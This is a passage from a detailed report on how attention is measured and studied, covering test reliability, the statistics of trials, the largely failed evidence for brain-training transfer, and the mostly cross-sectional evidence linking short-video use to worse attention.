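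Strong and Price report a split-half reliability of .86 for gradCPT, based on the 24,858 All of Us volunteers. They number the city and mountain pictures each person saw, calculate one d-prime from the odd-numbered pictures and another from the even-numbered ones, and correlate the two across people. Because each half is half as long as the real test, they correct the correlation r upwards with the formula 2r/(1 + r), which raises a correlation of about .75 to .86.

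Someone who slept badly will do worse on both the odd and the even pictures, so split-half reliability treats the effect of a bad night as a lasting trait. For the same stop-signal score, Hedge and colleagues found reliabilities of .82 to .89 between odd and even trials, but only .36 and .49 across three weeks. They attribute part of the higher figures to the way the task adjusts its delay from trial to trial, which makes neighbouring trials depend on each other. The tilting-controller test from MacKay-Brandt and colleagues has a split-half reliability of .999 in 166 adults. It takes 30 readings a second, so near-perfect agreement within a session isn't surprising, and it doesn't predict how well scores would agree a month later.

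Rosenberg (2020) analysed data from 49 adults who took a ten-minute version of the gradCPT in a brain scanner twice, about three weeks apart. The retest correlation was .71. With 49 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .5 to about .8.

The version people take at home lasts four minutes, so its retest reliability is probably lower. The split-half figure implies that about 14% of the variance in a four-minute score is noise from having so few pictures, which ten minutes of pictures would cut to about 6%. If 71% of the variance in the ten-minute scores is stable and 6% is noise, the remaining 23% must come from how attentive each person was that day. With the four-minute noise added back, the stable share falls to about 65%. This rough estimate mixes two very different samples, but it is close to the Squared tasks' .67.

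People's attention varies a lot from day to day. Rosenberg also followed one 56-year-old man through 30 sessions over ten months. His d-prime ranged from 1.30 to 4.45, with a standard deviation of 0.85, compared with 0.77 among the 49 adults in their first session. This suggests that one person's scores can vary as much between days as scores vary between people, though he was only one man, and the pictures weren't always shown at quite the same speed in the scanner.

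Repeated testing averages out good and bad days. *Glycemic Variability and Fluctuations in Cognitive Status* reports an internal reliability of .82 for a one-minute gradCPT in a sample of 5,039 people.

*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples* gave that short test to 198 adults with type 1 diabetes, from the same project as *Glycemic Variability and Fluctuations in Cognitive Status*, and to 128 people recruited online. Both groups took it on their own phones three times a day for 10 or 15 days. Averaged over all those sessions, the scores ranked people with a reliability of .95 or more, and about ten sessions were enough to come close to that. Differences between one person's sessions were less reliable, at about .55, so nearly half of the variation from one session to the next was noise.

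### What noise does to a trial

Noise makes a product's effect look smaller than it is, because it widens the spread of scores that goes into d. The rule is

observed d ≈ true d × √reliability

Suppose people's stable ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and a product lowers everyone's by 1 point, a true d of 0.10. With a reliability of .67, the observed scores have a variance of 100/.67, or about 149, and a standard deviation of 12.2, so the observed d is 1/12.2, or 0.08. At a reliability of .40 it would be 0.06. Using gradCPT's split-half reliability of .86 would give 0.09, which is too high if the aim is to detect a change in stable ability. The number of participants a trial needs grows with the inverse square of d, so a trial needs about half again as many at a reliability of .67 than with a perfectly reliable test.

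That is a nuisance, but more participants can fix it, since comparing two averages doesn't require anyone to be ranked.

Reliability is a poor guide to choosing a test for a trial. Suppose a product added 3 milliseconds to everybody's flanker effect by slowing their responses to conflicting arrows. In Hedge and colleagues' first group, the flanker effect had a standard deviation of about 19 milliseconds, including measurement error, so d would be about 0.15. The raw reaction times to conflicting arrows were more reliable (.66 against .40), but their standard deviation was about 55 milliseconds, so d would be about 0.05. The less reliable score would detect this change better, because subtraction removes differences between people that have nothing to do with the product.

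Claims about which users a product affects are much more vulnerable to measurement error, because they depend on the difference between each person's two scores. If a test has a retest correlation of .67 and the product has no effect, people's scores will still change between sessions, with a standard deviation 0.81 times that of the scores themselves. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 27 users in 100 will appear to have lost half a standard deviation or more. If the product lowers everybody's observed score by 0.08 standard deviations, the figure rises to about 30 in 100. A large trial can detect this increase but can't identify the three extra people. Dashboard warnings to individual users that an app has hurt their concentration would therefore mostly reflect noise.

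Noise also weakens correlations, such as one between hours of use and attention, where both measures are imperfect. If the true correlation is .30 and each measure has a reliability of .60, the expected correlation is .30 × √(.60 × .60), or .18. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting this weaker correlation would take 239 people, instead of the 84 needed with perfect measures.

### Practice, devices and interruptions

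A developer who tests users before and after a month with an app, without a control group, will count any practice effect (a gain from having taken the test before) as a benefit of the app. On gradCPT, the practice effect seems small over two sessions. Rosenberg's 49 adults averaged 2.29 the first time and 2.15 three weeks later, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The effect may grow with repetition, since the man who took the test 30 times tended to improve.

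A control group that takes the same tests on the same schedule will also improve with practice, so comparing the two groups removes the practice effect. This works only if both groups keep taking the tests. If people who scroll a lot skip more test sessions, they get less practice, which may make the feed look harmful.

Differences in device can also bias the comparison. Random assignment should give both groups the same mix of phones and laptops at the start, but the product can change that mix. People given a phone-only app may start taking the test on their phones too, where scores tend to be lower. The developer should have each person take every test on the device they used in the first session.

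Interruptions are harder to control. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples*, participants had half an hour to find a quiet moment for each set of tests, but still reported interruptions in about 25% of sessions. Their gradCPT scores were about 0.3 standard deviations lower in those sessions. The median reaction time on a simple symbol-matching test hardly changed, because a few very slow responses have little effect on a median. The automatic flags in All of Us caught fewer than 1% of participants. The two groups took the test under different conditions, but the gap suggests that such flags miss most ordinary interruptions.

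Suppose a product sends enough alerts to raise the share of interrupted sessions from 25% to 35%. Average gradCPT scores would fall by about 0.03 standard deviations even if no one's ability changed, and a developer could easily mistake that drop for an effect on ability. Asking people after each test whether anything interrupted them, as the researchers did, adds only one question.

Careless participants can make a test look more reliable. Someone who never tries will score badly every time, and that consistency counts as a stable difference between people. In another of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, which used large letters made of small ones, a single student with an extreme error score in both sessions helped raise reliability from .74 to .82.

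### Is attention control one ability?

Researchers can describe an effect on the flanker task as an effect on attention control only if the various tests of attention control measure the same thing, and psychologists disagree about whether they do.

Randall Engle's laboratory at Georgia Tech, where Burgoyne and colleagues developed the Squared tasks, argues that there is one general ability and that poor measurement has hidden it. Two scores that are mostly noise can't correlate strongly, even if a single ability drives both. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore used better tests and estimated a common factor, which is what several tests share, excluding each test's own noise. The common factor for the three Squared tasks correlated at .81 with a factor built from older tests of attention control. It also accounted for 75% of the variance in a multitasking factor, measured with laboratory tasks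 meant to resemble busy jobs.

Klaus Oberauer and Alodie Rey-Mermet doubt that control tasks share a common factor. In a 2019 study with several colleagues, they scored the tasks by accuracy instead of reaction time to avoid the weakness of difference scores. The scores were reliable, but they still found no common factor. This is a problem for Engle's group, because noisy measurement can't explain the result.

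Rouder and Haaf doubt that the classic tasks can show whether the abilities they measure are separate or the same. True Stroop and flanker effects vary so little from person to person, compared with the noise from trial to trial, that we would expect a weak correlation in either case.

In the Cardiff data, the Stroop and flanker effects correlated at only .14, or .25 after correcting for unreliability. Stop-signal times and wrong go/no-go presses correlated more strongly, at .52, or .90 corrected, so they seem to reflect one ability. But people who were slower to stop had larger flanker effects in errors and smaller ones in reaction time. A single ability wouldn't produce that pattern, though a habit of trading accuracy for speed might.

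All three Squared tasks also reward speed, which could account for some of their common factor. Burgoyne and colleagues reply that lapses of attention slow people down, so what looks like mental speed is partly attention. The tasks' correlation with the older tests is better evidence for their view, because one of those tests, the antisaccade, gives no credit for fast responses. But they also found that processing speed and attention control both helped to explain multitasking, so the two don't seem to be interchangeable.

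A developer can report results before this question is resolved. It is safer to name the specific test, and to refer to attention control in general only if scores on tests with different formats change together.

Less of this literature covers sustained attention. In the phone study, statistical analysis separated gradCPT from tests of working memory and processing speed. But the sustained attention group contained only the long and short versions of gradCPT, so it may reflect something specific to telling cities from mountains rather than sustained attention in general.

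### Scores and daily life

People who report more attention problems in daily life tend to do worse on gradCPT, according to *Childhood Adversity and Dimensional Variations in Adult Sustained Attention*, and so do groups of patients with conditions that impair attention. Across the field, though, questionnaire scores correlate only weakly with task scores. In 2013, Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich reviewed 20 studies that used both to measure executive function, which is closely related to attention control, and found a median correlation of .19.

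Unreliable tasks explain only part of the weak correlation between tasks and questionnaires. If the tasks had a reliability of .60 and the questionnaires .80, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from .19 to about .27. The rest of the gap probably arises because tasks measure attentional capacity, while questionnaires cover everyday behaviour, which also depends on things like how often a phone buzzes.

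Questionnaires are highly reliable, but that doesn't make them better for a trial. Hedge and colleagues point out that designers of personality questionnaires want scores that stay the same when circumstances change, so a questionnaire about stable traits may miss a change that a product has caused.

Strong and Price say sustained attention is related to outcomes such as driving, school performance and job performance, and Burgoyne and colleagues make similar claims about attention control. These links come largely from comparing different people, so they don't show that lowering someone's score would make that person a worse driver.

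Even if the whole link between gradCPT scores and exam results were causal, a small effect on gradCPT scores would produce an even smaller effect on exam results. Suppose the two correlate at .30 and a product lowers gradCPT scores by 0.10 standard deviations. Exam results would then fall by about 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than half a mark on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 marks. A product could also harm exam results without affecting gradCPT scores, by taking up time a student would have spent revising. A developer who wants to make claims about schoolwork would do better to collect exam results.

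## Can attention be trained, and why did so many positive results fail to replicate?

People who practise an attention test will probably get better at that test. It is much less certain that they will also read for longer or drive more carefully, which is what people who buy attention training hope for.

Psychologists say a gain transfers when it shows up on something the person did not practise. Near transfer is improvement on a task like the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on a task unlike it. If speed training on one laboratory task made people faster on another, Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, would call that fairly near transfer. If it made them decide more quickly while driving, they would call that far transfer. They admit these judgements are partly subjective, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two tasks are.

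Doubts about far transfer are old. In 1890, William James described learning 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem at 50 seconds a line. After spending many days memorising *Paradise Lost*, he learned another 158 lines of Hugo at 57 seconds a line. James admitted to being tired the second time, and two of the four students who repeated the experiment did improve. Edward Thorndike later found that students who practised estimating the areas of rectangles got no better at other shapes.

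Raising people's attention scores won't necessarily improve their lives, even though the case for training rests on the fact that these scores predict how people do in life. Simons and colleagues illustrate this with the Useful Field of View, a test of visual attention. Older drivers who score badly on it have more crashes, but giving those drivers the answers beforehand would raise their scores without changing how they drive.

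### The n-back experiments

The most influential claim of far transfer concerned working memory, the ability to briefly hold and use information. Working memory is closely related to attention control and to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. In 2008, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that training working memory had raised fluid intelligence.

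Their participants practised a task called the dual n-back for up to half an hour a day. Every three seconds a square appears somewhere on the screen and a voice says a letter. The participant presses one key if the square is where it was n steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, R, K, the third letter is a match. The software raises n when the participant does well and lowers it when they struggle.

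Four groups trained on the n-back for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Each had a comparison group that took the reasoning tests twice and did no training in between. The trained groups improved more, and their gains appeared to grow with the number of training days, as a drug's effect grows with the dose. Other scientists cited the paper 142 times in its first four years, and companies built the n-back into commercial programs.

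Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) reviewed these experiments in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* before running their own. The graph that had impressed many readers combined four studies that used different tests. The 8-day groups took one reasoning test, and the others took a second test, with 20 minutes for the 19-day groups and 10 minutes for the 12-day and 17-day groups. The effect of more training days therefore couldn't be separated from the effects of the test and the time allowed. Taken separately, two of the four studies showed transfer and two didn't. Some groups had only 7, 8 or 11 people.

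Redick and colleagues assigned 24 young adults to 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 to 20 sessions of visual search, and 20 to no training. In the search task, people had to find a letter F among similar shapes and identify which way it was facing. Both tasks got harder as people improved. Earlier studies of more than 500 people had found no relation between visual search and working memory capacity. Assignment wasn't fully random, because the researchers at first matched the groups on test scores and later replaced people who dropped out, but the groups scored about the same at the start. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, memory and other abilities at the start, middle and end of the experiment.

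Both trained groups got better at the tasks they trained on, but neither gained more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. Yet 10 of 23 people in the n-back group said the study had changed how they went about their daily lives, compared with 5 of 49 in the other two groups combined. One said it helped them focus in class.

The trial was strong enough to detect the sort of effect reported earlier, since Redick and colleagues took effect sizes between 0.49 and 0.98 from the previous studies. It wasn't strong enough to rule out a small one. Scores before and after training correlated at about .53, so the standard error of a difference between the n-back and search groups was about

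√(1/24 + 1/29) × √(1 − 0.53²) = 0.23

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.46 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so a true gain of 0.2 could easily go undetected.

Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. People kept their skill at the trained task for at least six months, but it again did not transfer to any other measure. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* describes a six-week online trial with the same outcome.

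#### Pooling the trials

A single small trial can't settle an argument about small effects, so both sides turned to meta-analysis. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory: a meta-analysis* (Au and colleagues, 2014, with Jaeggi and Buschkuehl among the co-authors) combined n-back studies and found an average gain in fluid intelligence of about 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points.

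Critics replied that the average depended on the comparison group. Redick and colleagues summarise an analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme that covered several kinds of working-memory training. The average gain on nonverbal reasoning was 0.38 in 12 comparisons with people who did nothing, and 0.00 in 10 comparisons with people who were given another activity.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) extended this to 87 publications and 145 comparisons in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*. Gains shrank as the tests became less like the training, from about 0.8 on the trained tasks to 0.3 on other memory tasks and less than 0.1 on far transfer, according to the figures in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Studies with bigger gains in working memory did not show bigger gains in far transfer, which they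 should have if one caused the other.

For the n-back alone, the 2016 analysis found a gain in reasoning of 0.26 standard deviations against untreated controls and 0.15 against treated ones. The smaller gain would be worth about two IQ points if it were real, but it could come from selective publication. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues examined the pattern of published results from trials with treated controls and concluded that these trials had no evidential value.

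### Eleven thousand people online

In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature*, run with the BBC. They assigned 11,430 volunteers to six weeks of online exercises, to be done for at least ten minutes a day, three days a week. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider mix that included memory and attention, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions online.

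People improved on every exercise they practised, but they did not improve meaningfully more than the control group on tests they hadn't practised, even tests quite similar to the exercises. With thousands of people in each group, the statistical uncertainty in a comparison was about 0.05 standard deviations either way, around a ninth of the uncertainty in the trial by Redick and colleagues. Supporters of brain training objected that participants trained too little, and they did train for much less than the 10 to 13 hours in Redick's trial. That is a fair objection to applying the result to intensive programmes, but a weaker defence of an app that people use for ten minutes at a time.

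In October 2014 more than 70 scientists signed an open letter saying there was no compelling evidence that brain games reduce cognitive decline. Two months later 133 scientists and therapists signed an opposing letter that cited dozens of randomised trials. Simons and colleagues examined the 132 papers cited by the second group, along with those cited by leading brain-training companies. They found extensive evidence that training improved performance on the trained tasks, less evidence for closely related tasks, and little for distantly related tasks or everyday life. None of the studies met all of the review's standards for good design. Half of the 24 companies whose products the review covered cited no peer-reviewed evidence.

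Later work has had similar results. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) compared three months of a commercial brain-training app with an active control in 103 healthy older adults. The app users improved on all of the app's tasks, but the gains did not transfer to tests of attention, memory, speed or language.

### What expectation does to a score

The people in Redick's n-back group who felt sharper were probably sincere. They had worked hard at something difficult and could reasonably expect a benefit. Participants' beliefs about what a study will show can change its results, which is called an expectancy effect. It may change test scores as well as opinions.

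In 2016, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues tried to show that expectations alone could produce gains by recruiting students with two flyers. One advertised brain training and mentioned research showing that it could raise intelligence, while the other offered course credit for taking part in a study. Everyone then did the same hour of working-memory training, which was unlikely to change anyone's intelligence. Students who had answered the brain-training flyer gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points on reasoning tests, and the rest gained nothing.

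Only 50 people took part, and they chose which flyer to answer. Someone drawn to an advertisement for brain training may differ in other ways from someone who wants course credit, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of expectation. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects*, tested whether gains from expectation depend on believing that intelligence can grow. After an hour of training, people who held that belief did no better than people who didn't. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes mixed findings in the wider literature, including some studies where expectation changed how well people thought they had done but not how well they did.

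Trials need to subtract the effect of expectation, however large it is, and they usually do this with an active control, a comparison group given a different but equally plausible activity. Suppose trained people gain 0.50 standard deviations on a test, of which 0.25 comes from having taken the test before, 0.15 from expectation and extra effort, and 0.10 from the training itself. People who only took the tests gain 0.25, so the training appears to add 0.25. People in a well-matched active control gain 0.40, which leaves the correct difference of 0.10.

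The training and control groups need similar expectations for each outcome separately. In Redick's trial, the n-back and search groups reported similar effort and enjoyment, but the n-back group was more likely to believe that its memory and intelligence had improved. If its reasoning scores had risen, that belief could have explained the gain. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* describes a trial by Souders and colleagues in which participants, by contrast, expected more from the control group's puzzle games than from the training games. The training group still did better on a memory test similar to what it had practised, which expectation is unlikely to explain.

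Researchers can detect such mismatches by asking participants what they expect, but few do, and some raise expectations by accident. *Cognitive Flexibility Training* gave volunteers a booklet saying the researchers hoped to find benefits, and later found that most participants assumed they were in the experimental group.

### Action games and the missing studies

The most promising candidates for training attention have been fast shooting games, which require players to watch the whole screen for threats. In 2003 Shawn Green and Daphne Bavelier found that experienced players did better than non-players on several tests of visual attention. But people who already have quick reactions and broad attention may be more likely to enjoy these games, as Simons and colleagues point out. To address this, Green and Bavelier also had non-players play either an action game or *Tetris* for an hour a day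 over ten days, and the action group improved more.

Benoit Bediou, Bavelier, Green and colleagues pooled 15 years of this research in 2018. Habitual action gamers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than non-players. In experiments, training on action games gave an advantage of 0.34 standard deviations over control games, which is respectable because most of the control groups were also playing something.

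Joseph Hilgard, Giovanni Sala, Walter Boot and Simons reanalysed the training data in 2019 and argued that the figure was too high. One problem was publication bias, which means that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Another was what they called salami slicing, in which researchers publish several papers from one training experiment, so a meta-analysis counts the same participants more than once. When they corrected for these problems, the estimates fell, some of them close to zero.

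Small trials make publication bias worse. Suppose an app improves attention by 0.1 standard deviations, and many laboratories each test it with 20 people in the app group and 20 in the control group. The standard error is √(2/20), or 0.32, so a difference needs to reach about 0.64 to count as statistically significant. About one laboratory in 20 will find a difference that large by luck. If journals print only the significant results, every published trial will report an effect at least six times its true size, and a few will have the direction wrong. Averaging the published trials doesn't fix this, because the trials that found smaller effects are missing.

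Bediou and colleagues published an updated meta-analysis in 2023 with a stricter definition of action games, and the advantage from training was still about 0.3 standard deviations. Corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions about unpublished studies, and two careful teams can make different assumptions. A large preregistered trial, published whatever its result, would do more to settle the question than another meta-analysis. Even that trial might not show whether training helps someone read a contract for an hour, because the outcomes in this research are mostly computer tests of visual attention.

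People who choose to do brain training don't show even the advantage that action gamers do. Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, studied 60,222 people who took online tests of memory, reasoning and verbal ability. Those who said they did brain training scored no higher than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against the programs, since people who are worried about their memory may be more likely to take them up.

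### The strongest positive results

#### ACTIVE

The Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly (ACTIVE) trial is the largest American government-funded trial of its kind in healthy older people. It enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 to 94 (Willis and Rebok, 2019, *OVERVIEW OF THE ACTIVE STUDY AT 20 YEARS*). The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that got no training. Training took place in small groups over ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes.

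*Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?* describes the speed training, in which people had to identify what had appeared on a screen, starting with a choice between a car and a truck. The displays became more complex and appeared for less time. Each person's score was the shortest display time at which they were right 75% of the time.

Ten years later, the speed group had a 29% lower rate of dementia than the control group (hazard ratio 0.71). *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.998, which only just excludes no effect. The p-value was 0.049, below the usual threshold of 0.05 but well above the 0.017 that results from dividing that threshold by the trial's three training groups.

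Norma Coe and colleagues published a 20-year follow-up in February 2026, using Medicare insurance claims to identify dementia diagnoses. Among people who had speed training and later booster sessions, 105 of 264 (40%) had been diagnosed, compared with 239 of 491 controls (49%), a hazard ratio of about 0.75. Speed training without boosters made no detectable difference, and neither did memory or reasoning training.

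This is the most impressive long-term finding in the field, but it is hard to interpret because of how the researchers offered the boosters. Only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could get them. According to *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, a randomly chosen 39% of trainees got them. People who attend eight out of ten sessions at the age of 75 are probably healthier and better organised than people who don't, and the control group includes both kinds. It is safer to compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Here, a fair test of the boosters would compare eligible people who were randomly assigned to get them with eligible people who weren't.

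The control group also had no contact with trainers. But the memory and reasoning groups had the same number of sessions, in the same kind of small group, and got no protection against dementia. They serve as a partial active control, which makes company or attention from staff a less likely explanation. There is still no plausible account of how 10 to 18 short sessions could affect dementia two decades later. Gross, Rebok and Boot, who include ACTIVE researchers, acknowledge in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

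#### Children with ADHD

EndeavorRx is a video game that American doctors can prescribe for ADHD. Children steer a character along a course while responding to some targets and ignoring others. In the main trial (Kollins and colleagues, 2020), 348 children aged 8 to 12 played either EndeavorRx or a word game for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The main outcome was an overall score on the Test of Variables of Attention, a continuous performance test. The score rose by 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and 0.03 in the word-game group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

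Parents' ratings of symptoms improved by about the same amount in both groups. Without the word game as a comparison, the trial would have appeared to show that EndeavorRx relieved symptoms at home. It did show that a game about responding to targets and withholding responses improved scores on a test of the same skills. To sceptics, that looks like near transfer. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the game in 2020 on similarly narrow terms, for improving attention as measured by computer tests.

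Other training programs for ADHD have also had little effect on symptoms at home and at school. Egeland, Aarlien and Saunes (2013), in *Few Effects of Far Transfer of Working Memory Training in ADHD*, randomly assigned 67 children to a working-memory program called Cogmed or to a control group. Reading and mathematics improved, but psychomotor speed was the only neuropsychological measure that did, and neither parents nor teachers saw any change in symptoms. In 2023, Samuel Westwood and colleagues pooled 36 randomised trials of computerised training for ADHD. Among raters who probably didn't know which children had trained, they found no reliable effect on overall symptoms and a small effect on inattention, with an effect size of about 0.17.

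#### Meditation

Mindfulness meditation has better support than most computer training programs, though the gains are small. Nur Hani Zainal and Michelle Newman combined 111 randomised trials in 2023 and reported small to moderate benefits on several measures, including sustained attention. These trials are hard to blind because participants know whether they are meditating. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, a 2024 pooling of six earlier meta-analyses, compared mindfulness, exercise, video games and computerised memory training. The overall gain in working memory was small, and there was too little data to rank the interventions.

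### The Lumosity case

Lumosity, a set of brain games from the company Lumos Labs, was probably the most heavily advertised product in this field. In January 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the company with deceptive advertising over claims that the games could improve performance at work and school and stave off memory loss. The company settled, and because of its finances it paid only $2 million of the $50 million judgment.

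By then, Lumos Labs had a large randomised trial. In *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* (2015), Hardy, Nelson and colleagues, most of them company employees, compared ten weeks of Lumosity with ten weeks of online crosswords. The Lumosity group improved more on the company's own test battery, by about 0.25 standard deviations. But *Computerized Cognitive Training by Healthy Older and Younger Adults* explains that the company recruited by emailing people who had already signed up for the free version. Someone who joins Lumosity to sharpen their mind and then receives crosswords is likely to guess that they are in the control group. Only 4,715 of the 9,919 people who entered the trial finished and provided complete data, and they may have been the ones who felt they were improving.

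The settlement requires randomised, adequately controlled trials, blinded as far as practicable, for claims about performance at school, at work or in athletics, or about age-related decline and cognitive impairment. Other claims about the games' benefits need research that professionals in the field generally accept as reliable. The order bound only Lumos Labs, but other developers can use it as a guide to what the FTC expects if they want to advertise that an assistant improves concentration at work.

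### The same errors in a test of harm

Most of these errors could just as easily make a product appear to weaken attention. People who give up a video feed for a month may believe that their concentration has improved, as many of the n-back trainees did after training. A fair comparison group would give up something else that sounds equally worth giving up, instead of carrying on as before.

Expectations of harm can change what people report. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes a study in which researchers told participants that a tone would improve or impair their thinking. This strongly affected how well people thought they had performed but had no effect on their actual performance. In another study, a fake magnetic field led people to rate their performance on a 14-minute vigilance task as worse. Researchers who rely on questionnaires could therefore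 wrongly conclude that a harmless product damages attention, and a warning label could increase the damage people report.

Near transfer can also be harmful. For example, swiping through a feed might make people hastier on a phone-based test. Before calling this a loss of sustained attention, researchers would need to find a loss on a task quite unlike the feed, such as reading a long text on paper.

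If a researcher gives 17 independent tests and treats any result below p = 0.05 as a finding, the chance of at least one false positive is 58% (1 − 0.95¹⁷) when the product has no effect. Attention tests correlate with one another, which lowers the figure somewhat. Redick and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 to reduce false positives. A company or an outside critic could also pick the one test whose scores changed in the direction that suited them.

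An easier way for a company to get a reassuring result is to run a small trial and report that it found no significant harm. With groups of 24 and 29 people, as in Redick's comparison, a trial would usually miss a true loss of 0.2 standard deviations, which could matter a great deal for a product with a hundred million users. The developer would instead need an equivalence test, which requires deciding beforehand what size of effect is small enough to ignore.

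Publication bias could make feeds and chatbots look more or less harmful than they are. Journals and newspapers favor alarming results, and companies can withhold unwelcome ones. Some early claims of harm have failed to replicate, much as early claims of benefit from attention training did.

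## Do heavier users of phones and video feeds have worse attention?

Heavier users usually rate their own attention as worse on questionnaires, especially if they watch a lot of short videos and feel they can't stop. The gap is smaller on laboratory tests, and sometimes there is none. Almost all of the evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured people once and compared heavier users with lighter ones, so it can't show that the product caused the difference.

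### Short videos

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), by Lan Nguyen and colleagues at Griffith University in Australia, is the best-known synthesis, covering 71 studies and 98,299 people. Heavier use of short videos correlated with worse attention (−.38) and worse inhibitory control (−.41), the part of attention control that stops people acting on impulse. The team counted a correlation of .10 as weak, .30 as moderate and .50 as strong.

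Only 14 of the 71 studies measured cognition, and all 14 took place in China, according to *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* by Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025), an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Most of the others were about mental health. Brown was correcting Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist with a large following, who had summed up the results online as a finding about attention from 71 studies and more than 98,000 people. The attention figure therefore comes from 14 studies at most, and it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −.52 to −.22, according to esanum's *TikTok and Co*, so the average link could be strong or fairly weak.

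According to the technology site Silicon Canals, most of the 14 studies asked people to rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing them. Scores on questionnaires and tasks are only weakly related, so a correlation of −.38 with self-rated attention mostly reflects how heavy viewers see themselves.

Silicon Canals also reports that the studies covered TikTok, Douyin (its Chinese sister app) or short videos in general, and that none looked specifically at Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. News coverage also got this wrong, as in Dolan (2025), *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*.

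Newer reviews have the same problems. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under, 31 of them from China. The studies used 15 different questionnaires for addiction or problematic use. "Excessive" viewing meant more than two hours a day in one study and more than seven in another, so four hours a day would be excessive in the first but not the second. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30. Their rating scheme starts every observational study at "low", so a "low" rating alone doesn't mean a study was careless.

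*Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning in adolescents and youth* (Mona, Roshith and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 studies, 20 of them in China. Individual correlations between addiction scores and measures of attention ranged from about −.21 to −.60. Mona and colleagues write that short-video addiction impairs attention, but 21 of the studies were cross-sectional, and only three reported possible confounding variables (other differences between people that might explain the link).

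The best evidence of a gap on neuropsychological tests comes from people with problematic use. Macquarie University's *Problem screen use hits attention and higher-level thinking* describes a 2023 meta-analysis of 34 studies that used such tests. People with disordered screen use did worse, most of all on attention and then on executive functioning, and the kind of screen activity made no difference (Medical Xpress, 2023). But 20 of the 34 studies concerned gaming, and someone who has lost a job because of gaming isn't much like the average user of a video app.

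Task-based studies of short-video use tend to be small. *Mobile phone short video use negatively impacts attention functions* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 people on the Attention Network Test, a flanker task with warning cues. In a study of that size, a correlation of −.38 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.60 to −.11.

### Why addiction scales give the biggest numbers

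The size of the link depends heavily on how researchers measured use. Brown lists the correlations with cognition:

| How the studies measured use | Correlation with cognition |
|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −.20 |
| Addiction scales | −.37 |
| "Intensity", meaning emotional attachment to the app | −.55 |

Compulsive viewing may do more harm than long viewing. Alternatively, addiction scales may partly measure attention control, in which case some of the correlation would exist even if viewing did no harm. *The relationship between short-video addiction tendency and inhibitory control in university students* describes short-video addiction in terms of craving, difficulty controlling use and continuing despite knowing the consequences, and defines inhibitory control as the ability to overcome strong inner tendencies and outside temptations. By those definitions, someone who can't stop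 watching has both a high addiction tendency and poor inhibitory control.

A small calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an addiction scale has ten questions, seven about how much people watch and three about losing control. A separate self-control questionnaire has ten questions of its own. Each answer has a variance of 1, answers to questions on the same subject correlate at .5, and watching has no relation whatever to self-control. The variance of the addiction total is then 34, the variance of the self-control total is 55, and the covariance between them is 3 × 10 × 0.5 = 15. So

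r = 15 / √(34 × 55) = .35

If three out of ten questions overlapped, they would produce a correlation about as large as the one Nguyen's team found for addiction scales, even if viewing had no effect on anyone. Real scales vary in how much they overlap, so this doesn't show that the whole link is an artefact. A researcher could test that by dropping the overlapping questions and recalculating the correlation.

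Sometimes the measure of attention includes use of the app. *Academic burnout in the TikTok era* measured declining concentration with items such as "I frequently have trouble concentrating on other tasks after using short video apps." A person who never watches short videos can hardly agree with that, however distracted they are.

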